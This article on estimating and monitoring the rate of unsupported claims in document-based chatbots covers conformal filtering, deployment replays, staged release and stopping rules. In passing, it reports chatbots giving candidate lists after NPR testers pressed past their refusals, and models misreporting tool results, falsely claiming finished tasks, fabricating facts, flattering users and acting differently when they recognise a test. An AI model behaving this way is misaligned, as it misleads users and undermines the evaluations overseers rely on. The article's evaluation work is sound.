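A team can check whether its test questions resemble real ones, but this doesn't measure the failure rate on real questions unlike those in the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared two public benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The paper concludes that a team can't infer anything about deployment from a clean benchmark result without an assumption that links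 the two. The same logic applies to unsupported claims. Importance weighting, for example, assumes that the test covers every kind of question and that the prompt fails as often on each kind in deployment as in the test.

A familiar question asked in a different way may also act as a new kind of question. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes a test of five chatbots that NPR, the US public radio network, ran and reported in November. All five at first declined to recommend candidates in New York races. NPR got around most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts four of the five had produced lists of candidates. A test that asked each chatbot only once would have recorded five refusals. NPR was testing recommendations, but a document-based service that at first abstains might also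 answer when pressed in the same way.

OpenAI objected that NPR's test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about frequency, since Anthropic found requests for whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. NPR's result shows that the failure can happen, but a team would need to know what share of its traffic such requests make up to tell how much the failure adds to the overall rate.

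Researchers seldom check whether their results hold on outside data. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. All 30 tested their models on data set aside from the collection used to develop them, but only two reported testing on separate datasets, and both scored those summaries with automated metrics alone. Half of the studies used MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records from a single US medical center. Summaries of general practice notes could have a quite different rate of unsupported claims, and these studies provide almost no evidence on whether they do.

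### New documents and different searches

Adding documents can make answers to old questions worse. If the library opens a second branch and adds its pages to the collection, a search for Sunday opening hours may return the wrong branch's hours. Rerunning the old test on the new collection would reveal this if someone first rechecks the reference answers. The old test wouldn't reveal failures on new questions about the added pages.

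The retriever can also return different passages because users phrase their questions differently, as the earlier experiments with paraphrased questions found. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) measured how far search results for model-written queries differ from those for human queries. It used rank-biased overlap, which gives the top results the most weight and ranges from 0 for rankings with nothing in common to 1 for identical rankings. With BM25 as the retriever, the average overlap was between 0.10 and 0.23, depending on how the researchers prompted the model. A team that tested only model-written questions may therefore have measured its template on passages that real users' searches rarely return.

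Documents that cover several places are another source of errors. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, and that some presented outdated information as current. A service that expands from one nation to four could start applying one nation's rules to the others even if its template stays the same, and a test built for the original nation would contain no question that exposes the error.

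### A new model behind the same prompt

Many services call a model that another company hosts. If a service requests the model by a general name instead of a fixed version, the provider can replace the model while the prompt and the service's code stay the same. Only repeating the measurement can then show whether the rate of unsupported claims has changed.

When Full Fact repeated its questions, it found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case where a model abandoned a coherent answer. Repeating a question doesn't identify the cause, which could be an update to the model, different web search results, or random variation in the model's answers. With only 22 questions, the result is better evidence that answers change between days than of how often they do. A team that runs its whole test in one afternoon will miss these changes, so it should repeat a few dozen of the questions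 daily for a week or two before release.

Poor records make it hard to tell which model a published rate describes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that 192 of 216 medical studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because they documented their prompts, model versions and evaluation methods inadequately.

Outside testers may not be able to tell which model version users receive. In a test of whether chatbots repeat misinformation, Full Fact sampled three Gemini models through Google's developer interface because it couldn't tell which one the public app used. Google replied that the test had used outdated models through a channel that doesn't represent how most people use AI, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the results don't establish what the website's users saw at the time of the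 original test.

### The software around the model

The model's answers also depend on the software that passes questions to it. A consumer app may add its own instructions, include earlier messages, run a web search or filter the answer. A developer interface may do none of these, so the same model can produce unsupported claims at a different rate in each.

In the other test in NPR's report, Dewey Square Group put voters' questions to seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated. The main dispute was whether that rate would hold in deployment. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the testers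 did part of their research through the developer interface. The nonprofit said that Claude's answers there were comparable to its answers on the web, according to Bot Mutiny.

The comparison weakens Anthropic's objection but doesn't settle it, because the comparison was internal and Bot Mutiny gives no figures for it. Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai to improve responses to requests for voting advice, so even a test on the web could have gone out of date within weeks.

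A team testing its own service can avoid this argument by sending the test questions through the complete system that users will reach. The team should log the full text that the model receives. If the app shortens long passages to fit a limit and cuts the sentence with the answer, the team can then see this in the log.

### A judge that makes different mistakes

A change in the questions can make the correction for the judge's errors wrong, even if the judge stays the same. The Rogan–Gladen correction can still work when the true rate changes, as Lee and colleagues found, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both are averages over different kinds of answers, so a new mix of answers can change them.

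Suppose the judge passes 98% of supported answers to routine questions but only 90% of those to policy exceptions, and its sensitivity is 85% for both. Its overall specificity is 97.3% at the original 90/10 mix and 95.0% at the 60/40 mix, so the share of supported answers that it wrongly flags nearly doubles. At the 60/40 mix, it flags about 9.0% of all answers. If the team corrects that figure with the old specificity, it estimates that 7.6% of answers are unsupported, when the true rate is 5.0%.

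The calibration set could have revealed this problem, because the team can use it to calculate specificity separately for each kind of question and then combine the corrected rates. The team can't do that for a new kind of question, or for a new model's longer answers, until people have labeled some of them. If the judge is a hosted model, its version can change too. The team can check whether its verdicts have changed by running it regularly on the same labeled answers.

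### Filtering out doubtful claims

Conformal factuality uses calibration data to decide which claims to delete from an answer before the user sees it. *Conformal Policy Control* attributes the basic rule to Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets it out in full. The procedure is:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%.
2. Generate answers to *n* calibration questions, split them into claims, and label each claim as supported or not.
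3. Have a scoring model rate how well the source supports each claim.
4. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold at which every claim scoring above it is supported.
5. Sort these thresholds from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
6. In each new answer, keep only the claims that score above this final threshold.

For example, an answer might have two supported claims with scores of 0.95 and 0.90, an unsupported claim with 0.62 and a supported claim with 0.55. The answer's threshold in step 4 is 0.62, which removes the unsupported claim but also the supported claim that scored 0.55. With 99 calibration answers and α = 10%, the final threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 thresholds.

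The guarantee that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no unsupported claim depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration questions and the new question are equally likely to have come in any order. The threshold that the new answer needs is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 thresholds. The filter works if that rank is 90th or lower, which happens 90% of the time. This holds however good or bad the scoring model is, though a poor one will make the filter delete more claims.

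An answer with every claim deleted also counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that strict targets often left empty or uninformative answers. When the calibration set is small, one unusual question can decide how much the filter deletes from every answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used 30 calibration questions in each split of its 60-question experiments. For a 95% target, the rule picks the 30th of 30 ranked thresholds (31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up), which is the strictest.

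The guarantee no longer applies when exchangeability fails. Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to answers from smaller open models. The share of answers with no false claims fell below the target in some tests, especially on mathematics problems and at strict targets. People had labeled the GPT-4 claims, but the researchers generally used GPT-5-nano to label claims, so a difference in labeling may explain part of the shortfall.

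Replacing some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones sharply reduced the share of fully factual answers. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the target level, but the filter then left many more answers empty. This fix would also require a team to know in advance how common such claims will be.

A theorem in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) bounds how far a guarantee can fall when the distribution shifts. If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is at most ρ, a guarantee of 1 − α falls to no less than 1 − α − ρ. The paper is about optimization software, but the argument also applies to filtering claims. When only the mix of traffic changes, the distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in each kind's share. Going from 90/10 to 60/40 gives (0.3 +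 0.3)/2 = 0.3, so a 90% guarantee could fall to 60%. If 5% of traffic is of an entirely new kind, it could fall to 85%.

Several recent methods try to relax the requirement. Lin and colleagues give calibration questions more weight if they resemble deployed ones, using a classifier on embeddings as described above. They also add a term that makes the prediction more cautious when some weights are large. The method needs a batch of deployed questions but no labels for them. When the subject changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, it met its targets more reliably than the standard method. It hasn't been shown to do this for claims in long answers, and it can only reweight kinds of question that the calibration set contains.

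*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) provides a separate guarantee for each group of questions. This helps because one group's rate can be much lower than an overall rate of 90%. If filtered answers are fully supported for 95% of routine questions and 45% of exceptions, the average is 90% at the original 90/10 mix of routine questions and exceptions, but 75% at a 60/40 mix. If each group has its own 90% guarantee, the average stays at 90% or above for any mix of those groups. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold to each prompt's embedding, but it still calibrates on held-out questions, which must be representative of the new ones.

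*SCP-NL2TL* (2026), which translates written instructions into formal logic, gives no guarantee for instructions unlike any in its calibration set. The system first measures how far each instruction's embedding is from its nearest neighbors in a reference set, and sends unusually distant instructions for separate handling. Its designers can cap the share of ordinary instructions held back by mistake, but not the share of unfamiliar ones that get through, because no procedure working from a finite sample can detect every shifted input. A question-answering service could use the same kind of filter to pick out unfamiliar questions for people to grade, which would give the team its first labeled answers to such questions.

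## Replaying real traffic and measuring again after release

A team whose service already has users can test a new template on questions those users recently asked, instead of guessing what they will ask. The most detailed test of this approach is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next answer in each, and used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release.

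The study tested new models, not new prompts. Its 20 categories of misbehavior include hateful content and lying about tools, but not unsupported claims. It is reasonable to infer that the method would also work for a new template, since a template is another part of the configuration that can change while the questions stay the same, but the study didn't test this.

### How a replay works

The procedure has five steps:

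1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the candidate model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grading prompt for each kind, freeze it, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
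5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real answers and compare the rates.

To test a template, a team would keep the same model in step 2 and put each saved question into the new template. In step 4, it would grade the answers for unsupported claims, so it also has to save or retrieve the passages for each question.

Freezing the graders stops the team from changing its definitions once it knows the outcome. The graders' mistakes also affect the forecast rate and the rate measured after release in similar ways, so step 5 tests whether the replay resembled real use. The team still needs human labels to find out whether either rate is right.

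Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before release, improved their software after release, and registered new forecasts the day before they looked at the outcomes.

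### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety tests include hard prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine categories of disallowed content were tested both with these prompts and by replaying real traffic. Across three model changes, the real rate of disallowed content in a category rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%).

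Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremist content. Every model scored 0% on those prompts, so the prompts couldn't predict any change. Without these three cases, the replay was right in 9 of 10 and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. The replay still looks better, but the comparison is based on very few cases.

The forecast rates also had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of category and release. A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviors are over 100 times as common as others, and common ones tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecast and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

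These are some of the rates per 100,000 answers:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming to have finished a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

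The replay predicted the rise in false statements about tools almost exactly. Its least accurate prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behavior became three times as common, but the replay had predicted that it would nearly disappear, so the forecast was 21 times too low.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues measure forecast error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half the real rate and a forecast of twice the real rate both have an error of 2. The median error was 1.5. An error of that size would be too large for many decisions about templates. If the forecast rate of unsupported answers is 2%, the real rate could easily be 1.3% or 3%.

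For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by

−[*a* ln *p* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where *p* is the forecast rate and *a* is the real one. The score is lowest when the two are equal. The replay scored better than last time's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p*-value 0.66). The study therefore doesn't show that replaying conversations is more accurate overall than assuming nothing will change.

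The result depended heavily on one category. The researchers had at first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. With that mistake, the replay had a better average score than the old rates, though not significantly. After the correction, the old rates had the better average score.

The replay was more useful when rates changed substantially. Its forecast was closer than the old rate to the rate measured after release in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A team doesn't know beforehand whether a behavior's rate will change that much, so it should report the current template's rate next to the forecast.

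### Changed traffic or an unfaithful test

A replay can be wrong because users' questions have changed since the sample, or because the test treats the same question differently from the live service. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own real traffic. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

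forecast / real rate = (replay on old traffic / replay on new traffic) × (replay on new traffic / real rate)

Suppose the forecast is 15 per 100,000, a replay on the new traffic gives 10, and the real rate is 30. The forecast divided by the real rate is 15/30, or (15/10) × (10/30). The first factor compares two tests with the same model and test software, so only the traffic differs. The old traffic raised the forecast by a factor of 1.5. The second factor compares the replay with the real rate on the same traffic, so the difference comes from the test environment, which lowered the forecast by a factor of 3. The errors partly canceled, leaving the forecast at half the real rate.

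For GPT-5.4, the test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the replayed answers with different software from the live service, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return different pages a few weeks later.

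In a service that answers from documents, retrieval is the part most likely to differ between the replay and the original run. If the replay searches today's collection for a question from last month, the model may receive a page that didn't exist when the user asked. Using the current collection makes sense for a forecast, but the team then can't compare the new answers directly with the saved old ones. To compare the two templates, it should also run the old one on the current collection.

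A team can check its test environment before release by replaying the current template on its own traffic and comparing the result with the real answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports this check for GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI then compared a replay of GPT-5.6 Sol with a replay of GPT-5.5 on the same conversations, instead of with GPT-5.5's real rates, so that errors common to both replays would largely cancel.

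For example, 3% of answers in a replay might be unsupported with the current template and 2% with the new one, while graders find that 4% of the current template's answers in production are unsupported. If the test environment lowers both rates by the same proportion, the forecast for the new template is 4% × 2/3, or about 2.7%. That assumption may fail if the new template makes the model use its tools differently.

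OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed its replay software. A team should keep the software and graders that produced a forecast until it has compared the forecast with real answers.

Changes in traffic still matter, even though they caused smaller errors here. The rate of a typical misbehavior varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed ChatGPT's system prompt during those periods, so users' questions may not explain all the variation. Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations are probably the best to replay.

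### Replays that concern hallucination

Williams and colleagues' fabricated-facts category is their closest to hallucination, but it is much narrower than unsupported claims. The grader flags an answer only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its written reasoning that it isn't, so a claim based on a misread document would not count. The forecast for this category was 2.5 times too low, and it predicted a decrease when there was an increase.

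A closer example is the August 2025 test of GPT-5, described earlier, in which OpenAI measured factual errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI published the results on the day of release, so they do not include error rates measured afterwards. They are evidence that a company can measure hallucination on realistic traffic before release, but not that the measured rate held.

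In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations where users had reported a factual error. In the replay of ordinary traffic, OpenAI played down the forecast increases in misbehavior, saying that fabricated facts were very rare and that the judge used to detect them was imprecise. If a judge flags 0.3% of answers and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones, about a third of its flags are wrong.

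### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognized a hallucination test might similarly be more careful than usual, though none of these studies measured that.

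Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify whole conversations as real use or tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 98.9% to 100% of conventional test conversations as tests. Its reasoning suggested it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Questions generated for a document-based service may have similar signs, such as complete sentences that use the document's own wording.

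Models sometimes recognize a test even when it replays real conversations. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs. The figure was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. These figures cover only awareness that a model expresses in its written reasoning, so they aren't comparable with the 5.1%.

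In these coding tasks, another model simulated the tools' responses, and unrealistic ones could let the tested model recognize the test. Williams and colleagues found that the simulated responses were much more convincing when the model writing them could see the original conversation, the code at the time, and a database of past responses. A judge shown a real run and a simulated one picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without that information. A team whose chatbot looks up live timetables or account details could save past responses for the same purpose.

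### When a team has no logs

A new product has no conversations to replay, but one substitute is public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with three OpenAI models. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent traffic. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, significantly better than guessing.

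Conversations two or three years old did surprisingly well, but WildChat came from ChatGPT users, and the researchers were forecasting ChatGPT's behavior. WildChat would be a much worse match for a library's help service, where most questions depend on local documents. Even a few hundred old help-desk emails would probably be more useful.

Another option is to simulate the users. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests changes to the models and prompts behind its customer-service chatbots. A program called Snowglobe plays customers who react to the chatbot's replies, and it makes up the results of the chatbot's tool calls. The team states what it expects a change to do and sets a pass mark before running the old and new versions under the same simulator settings. Only versions that pass go on to a trial with real customers.

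Across four earlier versions of one chatbot, the failure scores from simulated conversations were highly correlated with those from real ones. Four versions are too few to show much about accuracy, and the scores covered failures such as failed card replacements and wordy replies, not hallucination. For this comparison, the researchers had also set up the simulator using real conversations, which a new service wouldn't have. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

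Simulated customers can expose failures that develop over several turns, but nobody knows how often real customers would ask the same things. A new service should therefore use the simulation to reject bad templates, but wait for a small pilot before estimating the rate of unsupported claims.

### What a replay leaves out

Rare failures may not appear in the sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A smaller service that replays 10,000 questions has a 37% chance of missing a dangerous error that affects 1 in 10,000. Targeted tests of dangerous topics are still necessary.

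Users may also ask different things once the new version is available. If a template starts offering to compare two policies, people will ask for more comparisons. Few of those requests will be in the old logs, and reweighting the old questions can't add the missing ones.

Each replay generates only one new answer. Earlier answers in the conversation were written under the old template, and the model may imitate them. The replay also ends before the user can respond. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several new turns. They were changing the model, though, and a template that asks a clarifying question before every answer could alter the rest of the conversation much more.

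Privacy rules limit which conversations a team can use. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from users who allow their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so its forecasts apply mainly to the remaining traffic. Similar exclusions could leave out most of the relevant questions for a service that people use to ask about their own documents.

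### Shadow runs and staged release

In a shadow run, the new template answers a copy of each incoming question while users see only the old template's answer. The questions and documents are current, and the new template runs on the live software, so the environment errors that made some of OpenAI's forecasts inaccurate are less likely. Graders can compare the two answers to each question. The team pays for a second answer to every question, and it has to block any tool that would take a real action, such as renewing a loan twice. A shadow run also can't show how users would respond to the new answers.

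A staged release can show this, but it exposes some users to the new template's mistakes. The team might give the new template to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, and keep the old template for the rest. It should assign users at random and keep each one on the same template, so that no conversation mixes the two.

The early stages are too small to measure a low rate, so that measurement has to wait for the later stages. If a service gets 10,000 questions a month, a first stage with 1% of users will produce about 100 answers in that time. At a true rate of 2%, only about two of them will be unsupported. The first stage can still reveal a serious fault, such as a template that cuts off every long document.

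Keeping some users on the old template shows whether a change in the rate comes from the new template. Suppose 2% of answers were unsupported before the release and 4% are unsupported under the new template. If the old template's rate has also risen to 4%, the likely cause is a change in the questions, the documents or the model, and going back to the old template won't help.

OpenAI also compared pre-release results with a live trial for GPT-5's sycophancy, its tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. These figures are fairly close, although the first is a change in an average score and the others are changes in how often the behavior occurred.

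### A continuing random sample and a stopping rule

After full release, people should keep grading a random sample of real answers. User complaints help find faults, but they can't replace the sample because users report only the errors they notice. The graders should use the same definitions as before release and check each answer against the passages the model received at the time, so the service has to save those passages.

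The team also needs a rule, written in advance, for when to withdraw the template. If it runs an ordinary 5% significance test every week, it will probably get a false alarm sooner or later, because each test is another chance for one. A rule adapted from the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s avoids this. The team chooses an acceptable rate *h*₀ and an unacceptable rate *h*₁, and keeps a running total. Each graded answer changes the total by

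- ln(*h*₁ / *h*₀) if it is unsupported
- ln[(1 − *h*₁) / (1 − *h*₀)] if it is supported

The team withdraws the template if the total reaches ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If the true rate is *h*₀ or lower, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however often the team checks the total.

With *h*₀ = 2% and *h*₁ = 5%, an unsupported answer adds 0.916 and a supported one subtracts 0.031. The rule then works out as follows:

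| Answers graded so far | Unsupported answers that trigger withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7 |
| 200 | 10 |
| 400 | 17 |
| 800 | 30 |

If the true rate is 5% from the start, the rule triggers after about 200 graded answers on average. It may never trigger if the true rate is below about 3.3%, because the total then tends to fall. A team that couldn't accept a 3% rate would have to choose a lower *h*₁ and grade more answers.

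A long run of good answers also pushes the total far below zero, which delays the alarm if the rate rises later. After 1,000 answers at a true rate of 2%, the total would be around −12, and a rise to 5% would then take over 900 more answers to detect. The team can avoid this by restarting the total at fixed intervals, such as every three months, but each restart adds a new chance, of up to 5%, of a false alarm.

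Severe errors need a stricter rule, because waiting for several wrong drug doses would be indefensible. For example, the team could stop the release after one confirmed severe error while someone investigates. The team should also keep the old template ready to use, along with the model version and settings it ran on.
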